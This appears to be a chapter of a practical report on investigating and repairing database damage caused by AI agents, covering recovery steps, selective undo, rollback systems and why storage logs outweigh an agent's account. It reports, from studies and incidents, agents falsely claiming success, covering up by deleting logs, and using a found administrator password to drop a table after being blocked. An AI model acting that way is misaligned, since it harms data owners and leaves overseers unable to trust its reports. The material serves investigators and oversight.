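The middle row comes from Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. Under those rules, a user could also roll forward again as long as they had changed nothing since the rollback. Replit's pages were also sometimes inconsistent. A version control page from about the same time listed the database as part of an instant rollback, without mentioning the box users had to tick.

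In May 2025, a rollback restored the database. A year later it no longer did so by default, and in November 2026 it did again, but only for the development database. Anyone checking an agent's claim about rollback has to use the rules that applied on the date of the accident.

An AI writes the checkpoint descriptions, so they are part of the agent's account of what happened. The timestamps are a better guide to which checkpoint to restore. The newest one may already contain the damage, because Replit's agent also creates checkpoints before it tries to fix a serious error.

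### An order of work

For a PostgreSQL database like the ferry company's, a sensible order is:

1. Stop the agent and then the other programs that write to the database. Closing the agent's chat window is not enough, because a script it started may still be running. The administrator should block its login and end its database sessions. If the deletion has not committed yet, ending the session undoes it.
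2. Pause vacuum and the recycling of log files, since both gradually destroy the remains of the old data.
3. Copy the logs and take a snapshot or full copy of the disks. Store the copies where the agent's credentials don't work, and record a hash of each file so that anyone can later check that it hasn't changed.
4. Save the agent's session, including its instructions, its commands and their output.
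5. Restore the earlier state to a side copy.
6. Compare the side copy with the live data and work out which changes were the agent's.
7. Repair the live data.

The first four steps come early because delay makes them less effective. The administrator can repeat a side copy or a comparison, but can't recover a log file once PostgreSQL has overwritten it.

Before ending other people's sessions in step 1, the administrator should look for a transaction that has been open since before the deletion. boringSQL shows how a session that opens a transaction, runs one query and then sits idle can hold up vacuum, which keeps the old rows in place. If an employee had opened such a transaction for a report at 13:55, with the isolation level set to "repeatable read", that session could still query all 12,000 bookings at 14:40. The employee could export them, but only while the session stayed open. This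 does not work with a transaction opened after the deletion or for a table that the agent truncated.

Turning off `autovacuum` stops new automatic clean-ups, and raising `wal_keep_size` makes PostgreSQL keep more old log files. Both changes take effect without a restart, which is best avoided because PostgreSQL writes a checkpoint as it shuts down and may then recycle log files. These settings help only for a short time, because ordinary queries can still clear away dead rows and the database stops working if the growing log fills its disk. The copying in step 3 should therefore start within minutes.

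Customers of a hosted database usually can't copy its disks or log, but they can take a snapshot, export the damaged tables and ask the provider to preserve the rest. They should also warn colleagues not to start a restore. On Replit, for example, anyone with edit access to the app can start one, so a colleague trying to help could overwrite the live data while someone else is still examining it.

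Repairing things in the wrong order can destroy data that survived the accident. In one test task from *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026), an agent has to clean up a Git repository in which coworkers' unfinished work survives only as commits that no branch leads to. The repository's history also contains leaked passwords, and removing them means discarding old, unreachable commits. If the agent removes the passwords before putting the unfinished work back on a branch, it destroys that work permanently.

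### When service has to come first

Sometimes an organisation can't wait for an investigation before restoring data. When PocketOS lost its database, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their reservations. Every hour without data harmed the firms, while the benefit of a careful reconstruction was uncertain. Crane restored the three-month-old backup, which put little evidence at risk because he could no longer reach the deleted volume.

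This is a good reason to postpone the comparison, but a weaker one to skip the snapshot and the saved session, which often take only a few minutes. It also helps to find the cause before reopening, because if a scheduled job or a forgotten script deleted the data, it may delete the restored data too.

Side copies reduce the need to choose between restoring data and preserving evidence. Check-in staff who need a passenger list before a ferry leaves at 15:30 can search a side copy from just before the deletion while the live database stays as it is. If the website also has to reopen, the company can connect it to the side copy and keep the damaged database disconnected under another name, so that nobody writes to it and it remains available as evidence.

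The company must then transfer its customers' later changes from the damaged database to the new one. It also needs a second side copy for the comparison, because each new booking now changes the first. Unless the provider can create branches, each copy of a very large database may take hours, so restoring in place may be the only way to reopen the same day.

### Undoing only the agent's changes

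Selective undo reverses the unwanted changes in the live database and leaves everyone else's work intact. It requires knowing which changes the agent made. The ferry company can identify them by comparing copies from just before and just after the agent's transaction.

Deleted rows are simpler to restore. The administrator selects the bookings in the before copy that are missing from the after copy and inserts them into the live table. The five bookings that customers cancelled later are in both copies, so they stay cancelled.

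For an altered row, the administrator should put the old value back only if the live table still contains the agent's value. Suppose the agent changed nothing but sailing dates. With both copies of the table loaded next to the live one, this command reverses the edits:

```
UPDATE bookings AS live
SET sailing_date = b.sailing_date
FROM bookings_before AS b
JOIN bookings_after AS a ON a.id = b.id
WHERE live.id = b.id
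  AND a.sailing_date <> b.sailing_date
  AND live.sailing_date = a.sailing_date;
```

The second-to-last line selects the dates the agent changed. The last line skips any booking whose date someone has changed again since, and an employee has to review those. Because the command sets only one column, it preserves the customer's 14:20 correction to a passenger's name.

The company should run the whole repair as one transaction and check the counts before committing. It expects 1,800 insertions and 240 updates, and can use ROLLBACK if the counts differ. Afterwards the table should have 12,030 rows, which is the original 12,000 plus 35 new bookings minus 5 cancellations. Another comparison with the before copy should show only the customers' changes.

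Restoring deleted rows can cause new problems. While the 1,800 bookings were missing, their seats looked free, and some of the 35 new customers may have bought them. If so, a rule against double bookings would make the insertion fail, and without such a rule two passengers would have tickets for the same seat. The administrator also has to restore linked tables in the right order, since a payment can't refer to a booking that doesn't exist yet. Many databases run code automatically when someone adds a row. If that code sends a confirmation email, the repair will send 1,800 emails unless the administrator turns the code off first.

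Selective undo can also keep the part of the agent's work that the user wanted. The bookshop owner had asked the agent to delete the forty dummy orders, so a good repair would restore only the 600 real orders and their entries.

Some tools do part of this work, but only if someone installed them before the accident. Pigsty's documentation describes E-Maj, a PostgreSQL extension that records changes to a group of tables and can return the group to a named mark. A company could set a mark before every agent session. But E-Maj reverses every change since the mark, including customers' changes, so it is more useful for tables that only the agent uses.

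### Changes that depended on the agent's

The hardest changes to repair are those that other people or programs made because of the agent's change. Suppose an agent at the bookshop changes the price of an atlas from 80 to 0. Half an hour later a customer orders the atlas and a cookbook that costs 25, and the website writes an invoice for 25. Restoring the atlas's price to 80 does not correct the invoice.

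Comparing the before and after copies won't reveal the wrong invoice, because it is in neither and looks like a customer's legitimate new row. To find it, the owner needs to know which transactions read the price while it was 0, and database logs usually omit reads. For a price, a crude substitute is to list every order for the atlas between the agent's change and the repair. That list would not include a discount or a monthly total that the website calculated from the wrong invoice.

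Computer scientists studied this problem for break-ins long before AI agents existed. An intruder's changes, like a careless agent's, end up mixed with legitimate work. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe two approaches. Compensation makes up for the harm, as when exchanges cancelled trades after the 2010 Flash Crash. Selective replay works out what state the system would be in if the bad action had never happened. The notes' examples of selective replay include Taser (2005) and Warp (2011). Taser traces an attack through the files it affected and reverts them. Warp does something similar for web applications and can rerun past requests with a security hole fixed.

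Retro, from 2010, is the clearest example of replay on the list. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues, describes how it records a detailed graph of which actions on a computer depended on which others. To repair the computer, Retro rolls back the direct effects of the unwanted action, then reruns the legitimate actions it influenced. In the bookshop, Retro would set the price back to 80 and rerun the invoice program, which would now produce 105.

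Recording all those dependencies slowed programs by 35% to 127% in the researchers' tests of Retro and produced between 4 and 150 GB of logs a day. Replay also can't determine what people would have done. The customer may have ordered the atlas only because it was free, and the shop has to decide whether to honour the price, ask for the other 80 or cancel the order. If an agent took one of the influenced actions, running the model again may produce a different action.

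eterDB's *Postgres with undo* (2026) describes a version of PostgreSQL 18 that applies some of this to ordinary databases. A user can reverse a single committed transaction, including one that dropped a table or column, while the database stays online. eterDB also records reads, so it can list the later transactions that used a bad value. The user can revert those too, or see which data will be inconsistent if they stay. In the bookshop, it should connect the invoice to the price of 0.

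These are the developer's own claims, and nobody seems to have tested them independently. Read tracking can also miss connections between transactions. If the website reads the price in one transaction and writes the invoice in another, the connection runs through the website's own code, which the database may not track. Tracking can also flag too much, since a report that only counts the books still reads the atlas's row. eterDB never deletes its history, so even a transaction from weeks ago should be reversible, but the history keeps growing and may retain personal data that a customer has asked the shop to erase.

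### Emails, payments and compensating actions

Restoring a database doesn't unsend an email or return a payment. If the bookshop's agent has charged a customer twice, the shop needs a compensating action, such as a refund. The refund returns the customer's money but doesn't restore the original state, because the bank statement now has three entries and the shop may have paid a fee. Some actions can be compensated for only poorly. The shop can apologize for a wrong email, for example, but the recipient has already read it.

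The standard way to organise compensations is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga breaks a long job into small transactions, each with an operation that can undo its effects. A ticket sale might reserve a seat, charge a card and then issue the ticket. If issuing the ticket fails, the program undoes the completed steps in reverse order, refunding the card and then releasing the seat.

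Several research projects have adapted this to agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM uses a language model to write the compensating actions when it plans a job, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate undo agent to reverse. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect such a rollback only after it has run. Its system works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so whoever approves the action can see whether and how it can be reversed. This seems especially useful for actions that can't be reversed.

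A restore can also make an application repeat actions that affect the outside world. Many applications keep their queue of unsent emails in a database table. If the ferry company restores that table to 14:02, the emails it sent at 14:10 will be back in the queue, and the application will send them again. The same can happen with refunds. It can happen even with a side copy, because a test version of the website connected to that copy may still have the password for the real payment service. The company should turn off outgoing emails and payments before it connects any program to restored data.

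Restoring the agent carries a similar risk. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents repeated an irreversible action in all ten trials where they were restored to a checkpoint just before it, and in none of the ten trials without a restore.

After a restore, the database may not match what has happened outside it. PocketOS's payment processor was still billing customers who were missing from the restored database. The company has to match each payment in the processor's records to a booking and decide which of the two to correct. Those records are also evidence, since the processor writes them and the agent normally can't edit them. Each compensating action, such as a refund, needs its own record so that a second employee doesn't repeat it.

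### Agents with built-in rollback

Few agent systems offer any form of undo. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, classified 435 works, mostly on agents that keep memories or other data between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27, about 6%, had any rollback mechanism. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after the data had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

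The survey does not cover the whole field, but it included a specific search for work on rollback and related subjects, so the low figure is unlikely to result from a poorly targeted search. The 27 also include three different things: reverting an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished job, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The survey describes the last as rarer still.

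Two systems published since then do report measurements. AgentRewind, from August 2026, records the agent's conversation and the files in its working folder every time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and conversation from that checkpoint, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

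Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4. The agent completed 62.2% of them when it could only continue from its current state and 87.8% with AgentRewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. The researchers also had agents retry 50 failed runs, each from the same point. Agents with AgentRewind succeeded on 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that simply continued.

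One task, given to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, shows how a repair can pass a check without restoring the original data. The agent had to repair a program for astronomical image files while preserving six deliberately broken files used for testing. Without AgentRewind, it overwrote the six files and later made new broken ones. The program correctly rejected these, but their contents didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake but went back to the moment before it, keeping both its earlier repairs and the six original files.

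Without the note, the success rate fell from 87.8% to 51.2%, lower than for agents that never went back. This is a reason to be careful with Replit's rollback, which also returns the agent's memory to the checkpoint. A user who rolls back should tell the agent what happened before letting it continue. An investigation still needs the full session, because the agent wrote the note.

AgentRewind can restore only files in the agent's working folder. Planarian, from September 2026, also covers a remote database. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, run the agent's commands in an isolated environment and take snapshots of its files and running programs. The agent's requests to the database go through an intermediary program, which turns each one into three steps within a single transaction:

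1. It saves the rows that the agent's command is about to change or delete.
2. It runs the command.
3. It saves the keys of the rows that the command affected.

The intermediary can then reverse an edit or a deletion by putting the saved rows back, and an insertion by deleting the rows with the new keys. To return to an earlier point, Planarian undoes the commands from last to first and restores the local snapshot. It refuses any request that it has no way to reverse. Unlike AgentRewind, it leaves the agent's conversation intact and adds a message that the rollback has taken place, so the agent still has its record of the failed attempt. The saved rows would also help an investigator, because they contain the old values that PostgreSQL's log omits by default.

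Planarian added about 1% to the time agents needed for nine system administration tasks, compared with 20% for a method that made a full copy each time. In 50 database tasks, with a snapshot after every request, the overhead was 3%. Guo and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded requests, so the result shows that the method is fast but doesn't show how well it would recover from a real accident. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier moments scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't. Part of that gain came from taking snapshots, which changed the game's timing and raised the score even without rollback.

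So far Planarian's intermediary handles only SQL databases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Planarian depends on compensating actions existing and succeeding, and that none of the recovery systems the paper compares removes the need to reconcile effects already released to outside services. Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using. The ferry company's database doesn't meet that condition because customers book and cancel all day. If a customer edited a booking after the agent did, restoring the saved row would erase the customer's edit.

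## When environment records outweigh the agent's account

Suppose the ferry company's agent insists that it only cleared expired seat reservations, while the write-ahead log contains 1,800 deleted bookings. Most people would believe the log. They would be right, provided that four things are true:

1. The mechanism that produced the record does not depend on what the agent says.
2. The agent could not alter or delete the record.
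3. The record covers the period and the data in question.
4. Whoever is using the record has read it correctly.

If all four are true, the deletion itself caused the log entries, so the company should believe the log where it conflicts with the agent's account.

An agent can learn what happened to a database only from the output of its commands, so even an honest and usually accurate agent can at best summarize that output correctly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that an agent's report "is not an independent observation". Trusting the database's log over the agent's account does assume that the logging mechanism works. But the database uses the same log to repair itself and update its replicas, so a log that was often wrong would soon cause problems that its owner would notice.

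### How often agents' reports are wrong

Studies from 2026 put the share of wrong or misleading reports anywhere from about 4% to 80%, largely because they count different things.

Whether false claims of success are measured against all runs or only failed runs matters most in customer service tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 published runs of a benchmark in which agents handle simulated requests, such as refunds, and a program checks the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those the agent still claimed in its closing message that it had done what the customer asked. That is about 6% of all runs but 36% of the failures. The higher figure is more relevant to someone investigating a deletion, who already knows that something went wrong.

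False claims of success made up nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani cautions that telecom was the only domain with this feature, so something else about it may explain the difference.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) is the study closest to the accidents described here. It gave small models tasks on nine kinds of database, with hidden traps such as clearing out test data that was easy to confuse with live data. A program compared each database before and after the task, without using the agent's account. In the main set, agents did damage in 739 trials. They wrote no report in 123 of these, nearly always because they had run out of turns. In the remaining 616 trials, at least 26 reports (4%) missed or denied the damage.

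That 4% is a minimum, because a report could pass the check just by naming something the agent had changed. The models had 8 to 12 billion parameters, so the figure may not apply to the much larger models that most companies use.

Larger models don't necessarily report more accurately. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, to review folders of files, and compared their final reports with the recorded tool calls. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. The agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and 80.4% of the reports from those runs were misleading. Most of the misleading reports explicitly claimed a full review, and the rest didn't mention the gap. An agent that says it has checked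 every backup is making the same kind of claim.

In ordinary work, most reports seem accurate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

Agents seem more likely to make false reports when they run into difficulties. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or missing files, and found that all of them commonly hid failures and claimed work they had not done. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing file systems. Among the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, apologised in 21%, and made false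 statements, such as fake test results or invented recovery steps, in 11%. People are more likely to post about dramatic cases, so these shares may not be typical.

### Records that the agent wrote itself

An agent with write access produces much of what an investigator later finds, including test results, commit messages, log files from its own scripts and rows in the database. The investigator can mistake any of these for an environment record.

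In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a routine data task in a folder containing a planted Python file with the same name as a standard module. If an agent's program loaded the planted file, hidden code ran and left a marker file on the disk. In one of the 90 trials, the hidden code never ran, but the agent saved its own report where the marker would have been. A check that only looked for the file gave the wrong result for this trial.

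The solution is to ask which process produced a piece of information, because where it is stored proves little. A single log entry can contain information from both the database and the agent. If an agent inserts a booking for an invented passenger, the log is good evidence that a transaction added the row at 14:03, but no evidence that the passenger exists. A database would have logged the records of fictional people that Replit's agent created as accurately as records of real people. Commit messages the agent writes are also part of its account. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) is about agents' descriptions of changes that don't match the code.

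Genuine output can also mislead if the agent chose which part to keep. In one session that Yang, He and colleagues studied, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the summary lines of its output and reported "All clean." The summary proved that the checker had run, but not that its result was clean, and a later check found an error. An investigator should rerun a test instead of relying on the agent's copy of the result.

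Asking a second model to read the transcript isn't an independent check either. Advani tested five models as judges, with several prompts. Given one false claim of success and one real success, even the best judge would have picked out the false one less than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

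### Records that the agent could change

An agent with administrator rights can delete the logs along with the data. In the experiment with the planted file, the hidden code ran in 62 trials. By the end, agents had deleted the marker in six of them and overwritten it in four, so the final state of the folder in those trials did not show what had happened. A monitor outside the agent's environment still had the full history. Its records also contradicted three final reports in which agents denied that the code had run, when it had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

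The usual protection is to copy each log entry, soon after it is written, to a place the agent's credentials can't reach or to storage that accepts additions but no changes. An agent could then stop the logging but couldn't remove the entries already copied, and the last of these would show roughly when the logging stopped. Entries from the last few seconds or minutes before that could still be lost, depending on how quickly the copies are made.

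A log described as append-only may still be editable. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They call OpenClaw's daily logs append-only, but the agents could edit these files. An investigator has to check the files' actual permissions.

An agent may also gain permissions it didn't start with, so what it could have done depends on which credentials it could have found. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in an ordinary table, then ran 4,032 trials with agents whose own logins had limited rights. The password appeared in the agent's output in 106 trials, and the agent used it in 24, mostly after the database had refused a command. PocketOS's agent likewise used a token that nobody had meant to give it.

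Some people, such as a provider's engineers, can alter almost any log, but this matters only if they might have had a reason to, since the question is what the agent could have changed. If the agent could have altered a log, the log is weaker evidence, but without signs of tampering it is usually still better than the agent's word. An agent can delete a log with one command, but editing it so that it still agrees with the backups, the replicas and the live tables is much harder.

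### Records with gaps

A missing entry shows that something didn't happen only if the record is complete, and many records aren't. MySQL's binary log is on by default, but Kaya and colleagues loaded their test data with logging turned off and cleared the log before each trial. A search of that log would not have found the original rows, although they had existed. Chat logs from coding agents have similar gaps. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, warns that an agent may run tools and edit files outside the chat log, so an action missing from the log may still have happened.

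A record can also be complete but too coarse. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses an OpenClaw agent that purged the emails of a safety director at Meta. If the agent did this through a shell command, the harness's record could show that nobody had approved the command, but not which emails it deleted.

Gaps in a log do much less harm to evidence that something did happen. If the ferry company's log contains 1,800 deletions and the matching commit record, the bookings were deleted, even if half of the day's log is missing. But to confirm an agent's claim that it changed nothing else, the company needs an unbroken series of log files and has to check every table.

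It is also worth testing whether the record can detect the kind of damage in question. Before their experiment, Kaya and colleagues deliberately damaged each database to make sure their program would detect it. An administrator can similarly delete a dummy row and check that the deletion appears in the log. This test shows only that logging works now, so the administrator still has to check the log positions from the time of the accident for gaps.

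The main measure in that study missed some deletions because it tracked only every fiftieth row of the live data. In 19 of 612 trials of one task, agents deleted live orders without touching any of the tracked rows, and the researchers noticed only when they read the transcripts.

### Records that people misread

A dashboard may misreport what is in storage, as Railway's did when it no longer listed backups for a database that the company could still restore. Someone who trusts the dashboard may think the records support the agent's account, even though the dashboard is the wrong record to check.

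Agents make this mistake too. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, had seven models copy files between sites of a live storage service or delete them from every site. Changes there take time to spread, so a separate program checked the real state every three seconds until a 30-second deadline. In the 56 copying trials without an artificial delay, 23 copies missed the deadline, and the agents reported 21 of those as done. They had read something back in 20 of the 21 cases:

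| What the agent had read | False reports |
|---|---|
| Nothing at the destination, but it reported success anyway | 6 |
| The transfer job's successful submission, not the file | 5 |
| A file that really arrived, but after the deadline | 5 |
| The size of the whole folder, not of the file | 4 |
| Nothing at all, because it didn't check | 1 |

The deletions failed in a similar way. Of the 16 that were incomplete at the deadline, the agents reported 12 as done, each time after checking. A single check of the true state at the time of the report would have passed 9 of the 16, so even an independent check can miss a failure if it runs at the wrong time.

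*Incident-Arena* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an outside process broke a database again about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, always after a test write that happened to succeed between two breakages. Without the outside process, it fixed the fault and reported this correctly in all 17 runs. Repeating the test write a few times would probably have prevented the false reports.

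Investigators' own software can also misread a record. In one trial, an agent renamed the live orders table *orders_old* and left every row intact, but Kaya and colleagues' program counted the rows as lost. The program also flagged 49 of the agents' written reports as omitting or denying the damage, but when the researchers read them, they confirmed only 26 as false and found the other 23 accurate.

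A record and an agent's account therefore sometimes conflict because the investigator and the agent read the same record differently. This is a good reason to reread the record before accusing the agent, but not to accept the agent's version. The second reading should be closer to the stored data, for example a query instead of a dashboard, or the contents of a backup instead of its size.

### Which test settles which claim

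An agent's message after an accident usually contains several claims, and they need different tests.

| Claim | Test | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "I deleted the table" | Look for the table in the live database | Looking in a copy or the wrong database |
| "The database was already empty" | Look for earlier deletions in the log | Using a log that starts too late |
| "I changed nothing else" | Compare everything with an earlier copy | Leaving out tables, accounts or settings |
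| "No backup exists" | Ask whoever runs the storage | Relying on the dashboard |
| "It cannot be restored" | Try to restore it to a side copy | Stopping after one failure |
| "I did it because I panicked" | No storage record can settle this | Treating the log as evidence of a motive |

An investigator can settle whether data is gone by inspecting the place where it is kept. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, someone asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its own email program and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

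An investigator has to try a restore to find out whether something is recoverable, and can't rely on inspection, because the same command can have different consequences on different systems. Kaya and colleagues ran 21 scripted mistakes on PostgreSQL, with no agent involved. Seventeen of them caused permanent loss when no backup had been prepared, but none did when there was a base backup and an archived log.

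Storage records can't show why an agent acted, but its explanation often includes a factual claim that someone can check. Replit's agent said it had panicked when it saw an empty database, and the harness's record could show whether it had looked at the database.

The rest is an explanation the model generated afterwards. Agents also give unsupported explanations when nobody is accusing them of anything. Yang, He and colleagues sorted 339 faulty claims from coding sessions, and 25 presented a cause as established when the evidence didn't support it. Someone with the full session could rerun it many times without the message about the empty database and see how often the agent still sent the destructive command. That would be evidence about what triggered the command, but it wouldn't show that the agent had panicked.

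### Successful and failed restores

One successful restore refutes the claim that data cannot be restored, but a failed attempt doesn't prove it, because the failure rules out at most one copy and one method. The attempt may have failed because someone entered the wrong time zone or because the newest log file hadn't reached the archive yet.

Some invented numbers show how unequal the two results are. Suppose the ferry company thinks there is a 70% chance that a usable copy of its bookings exists, and that an attempt to restore an existing copy works 60% of the time. A success raises the 70% to 100%. A failure lowers it only to 48%, because the attempt could fail even with a usable copy (probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28) as well as without one (probability 0.3). A second failure, by an unrelated method with the same odds, lowers it to 27%. The company would learn much less from running the same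 command again, because it would probably fail for the same reason.

Recoverability also changes with time. By default, ClickHouse, a database for analysing large amounts of data, lets an administrator restore a table within 480 seconds of its being dropped. If an agent says right after the drop that the table can't be restored, and someone first tries ten minutes later, the failed attempt doesn't show that the agent was right.

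A successful restore doesn't prove that the database is back to its state before the accident. In Kaya and colleagues' tests on MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the application's databases brought back all the protected rows but left in place an administrator account that one of the scripted mistakes had created.

Nobody can prove that data is unrecoverable as firmly as they can prove that it is recoverable, because nobody can try every method. The claim that it cannot be restored becomes credible when someone has listed every place where a copy could be, tried each one, asked the provider, and found out why each attempt failed. A known reason is much stronger evidence than an error message alone. For instance, if the only backup contains no rows, trying to restore it again is pointless.

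An agent that reports a total loss is sometimes right. Of the cases with known outcomes that Zhong and colleagues collected, 23% ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss. Users recovered the data easily in 31% and with considerable effort in 29%. If these cases are roughly typical, an agent that always reported a total loss would be wrong about three times in four.

### How to use the agent's account

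The agent's account is most useful as a guide to where to look. If it includes a command, a path or a time, an investigator can search a few minutes of the log instead of a whole day. The lead takes little effort to check, and it may be right. In one of Kaya and colleagues' trials on MariaDB, the database blocked an agent from dropping a table. The agent then found the administrator's password, used it to drop the table and said so plainly in its report. A comparison of the tables would have shown that one was missing, but not that the agent had used someone else's login.

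Agents tend to disclose more when asked specific questions than when asked for a general summary. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) asked the same model identical questions about the state of 37 tasks, once with only the agents' reports and once with the full records of their work. The share of questions the model could answer was 40.7 percentage points lower with the reports alone. The paper also found that agents disclose far more when asked directly than they include in routine reports. After an accident, "List every path you deleted and the command you used" is therefore better than "What happened?" It also avoids suggesting an answer, unlike the question that drew the confession from Replit's agent.

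An agent's account is more likely to be accurate when the agent can see the environment record. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that shows an agent which files each of its commands changed. With YoloFS, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. However, an account based on the record no longer counts as separate confirmation, because the agent is repeating what the file system recorded.

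*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' reports of their own progress are useful for diagnosing problems but unsafe as the only authority when trusted records can supply the same information. After some accidents no trusted record survives, because nobody turned on logging or the deletion included the logs. The agent's account may then be the best evidence available, and anyone who passes it on should say that it comes from the agent and could not be checked.
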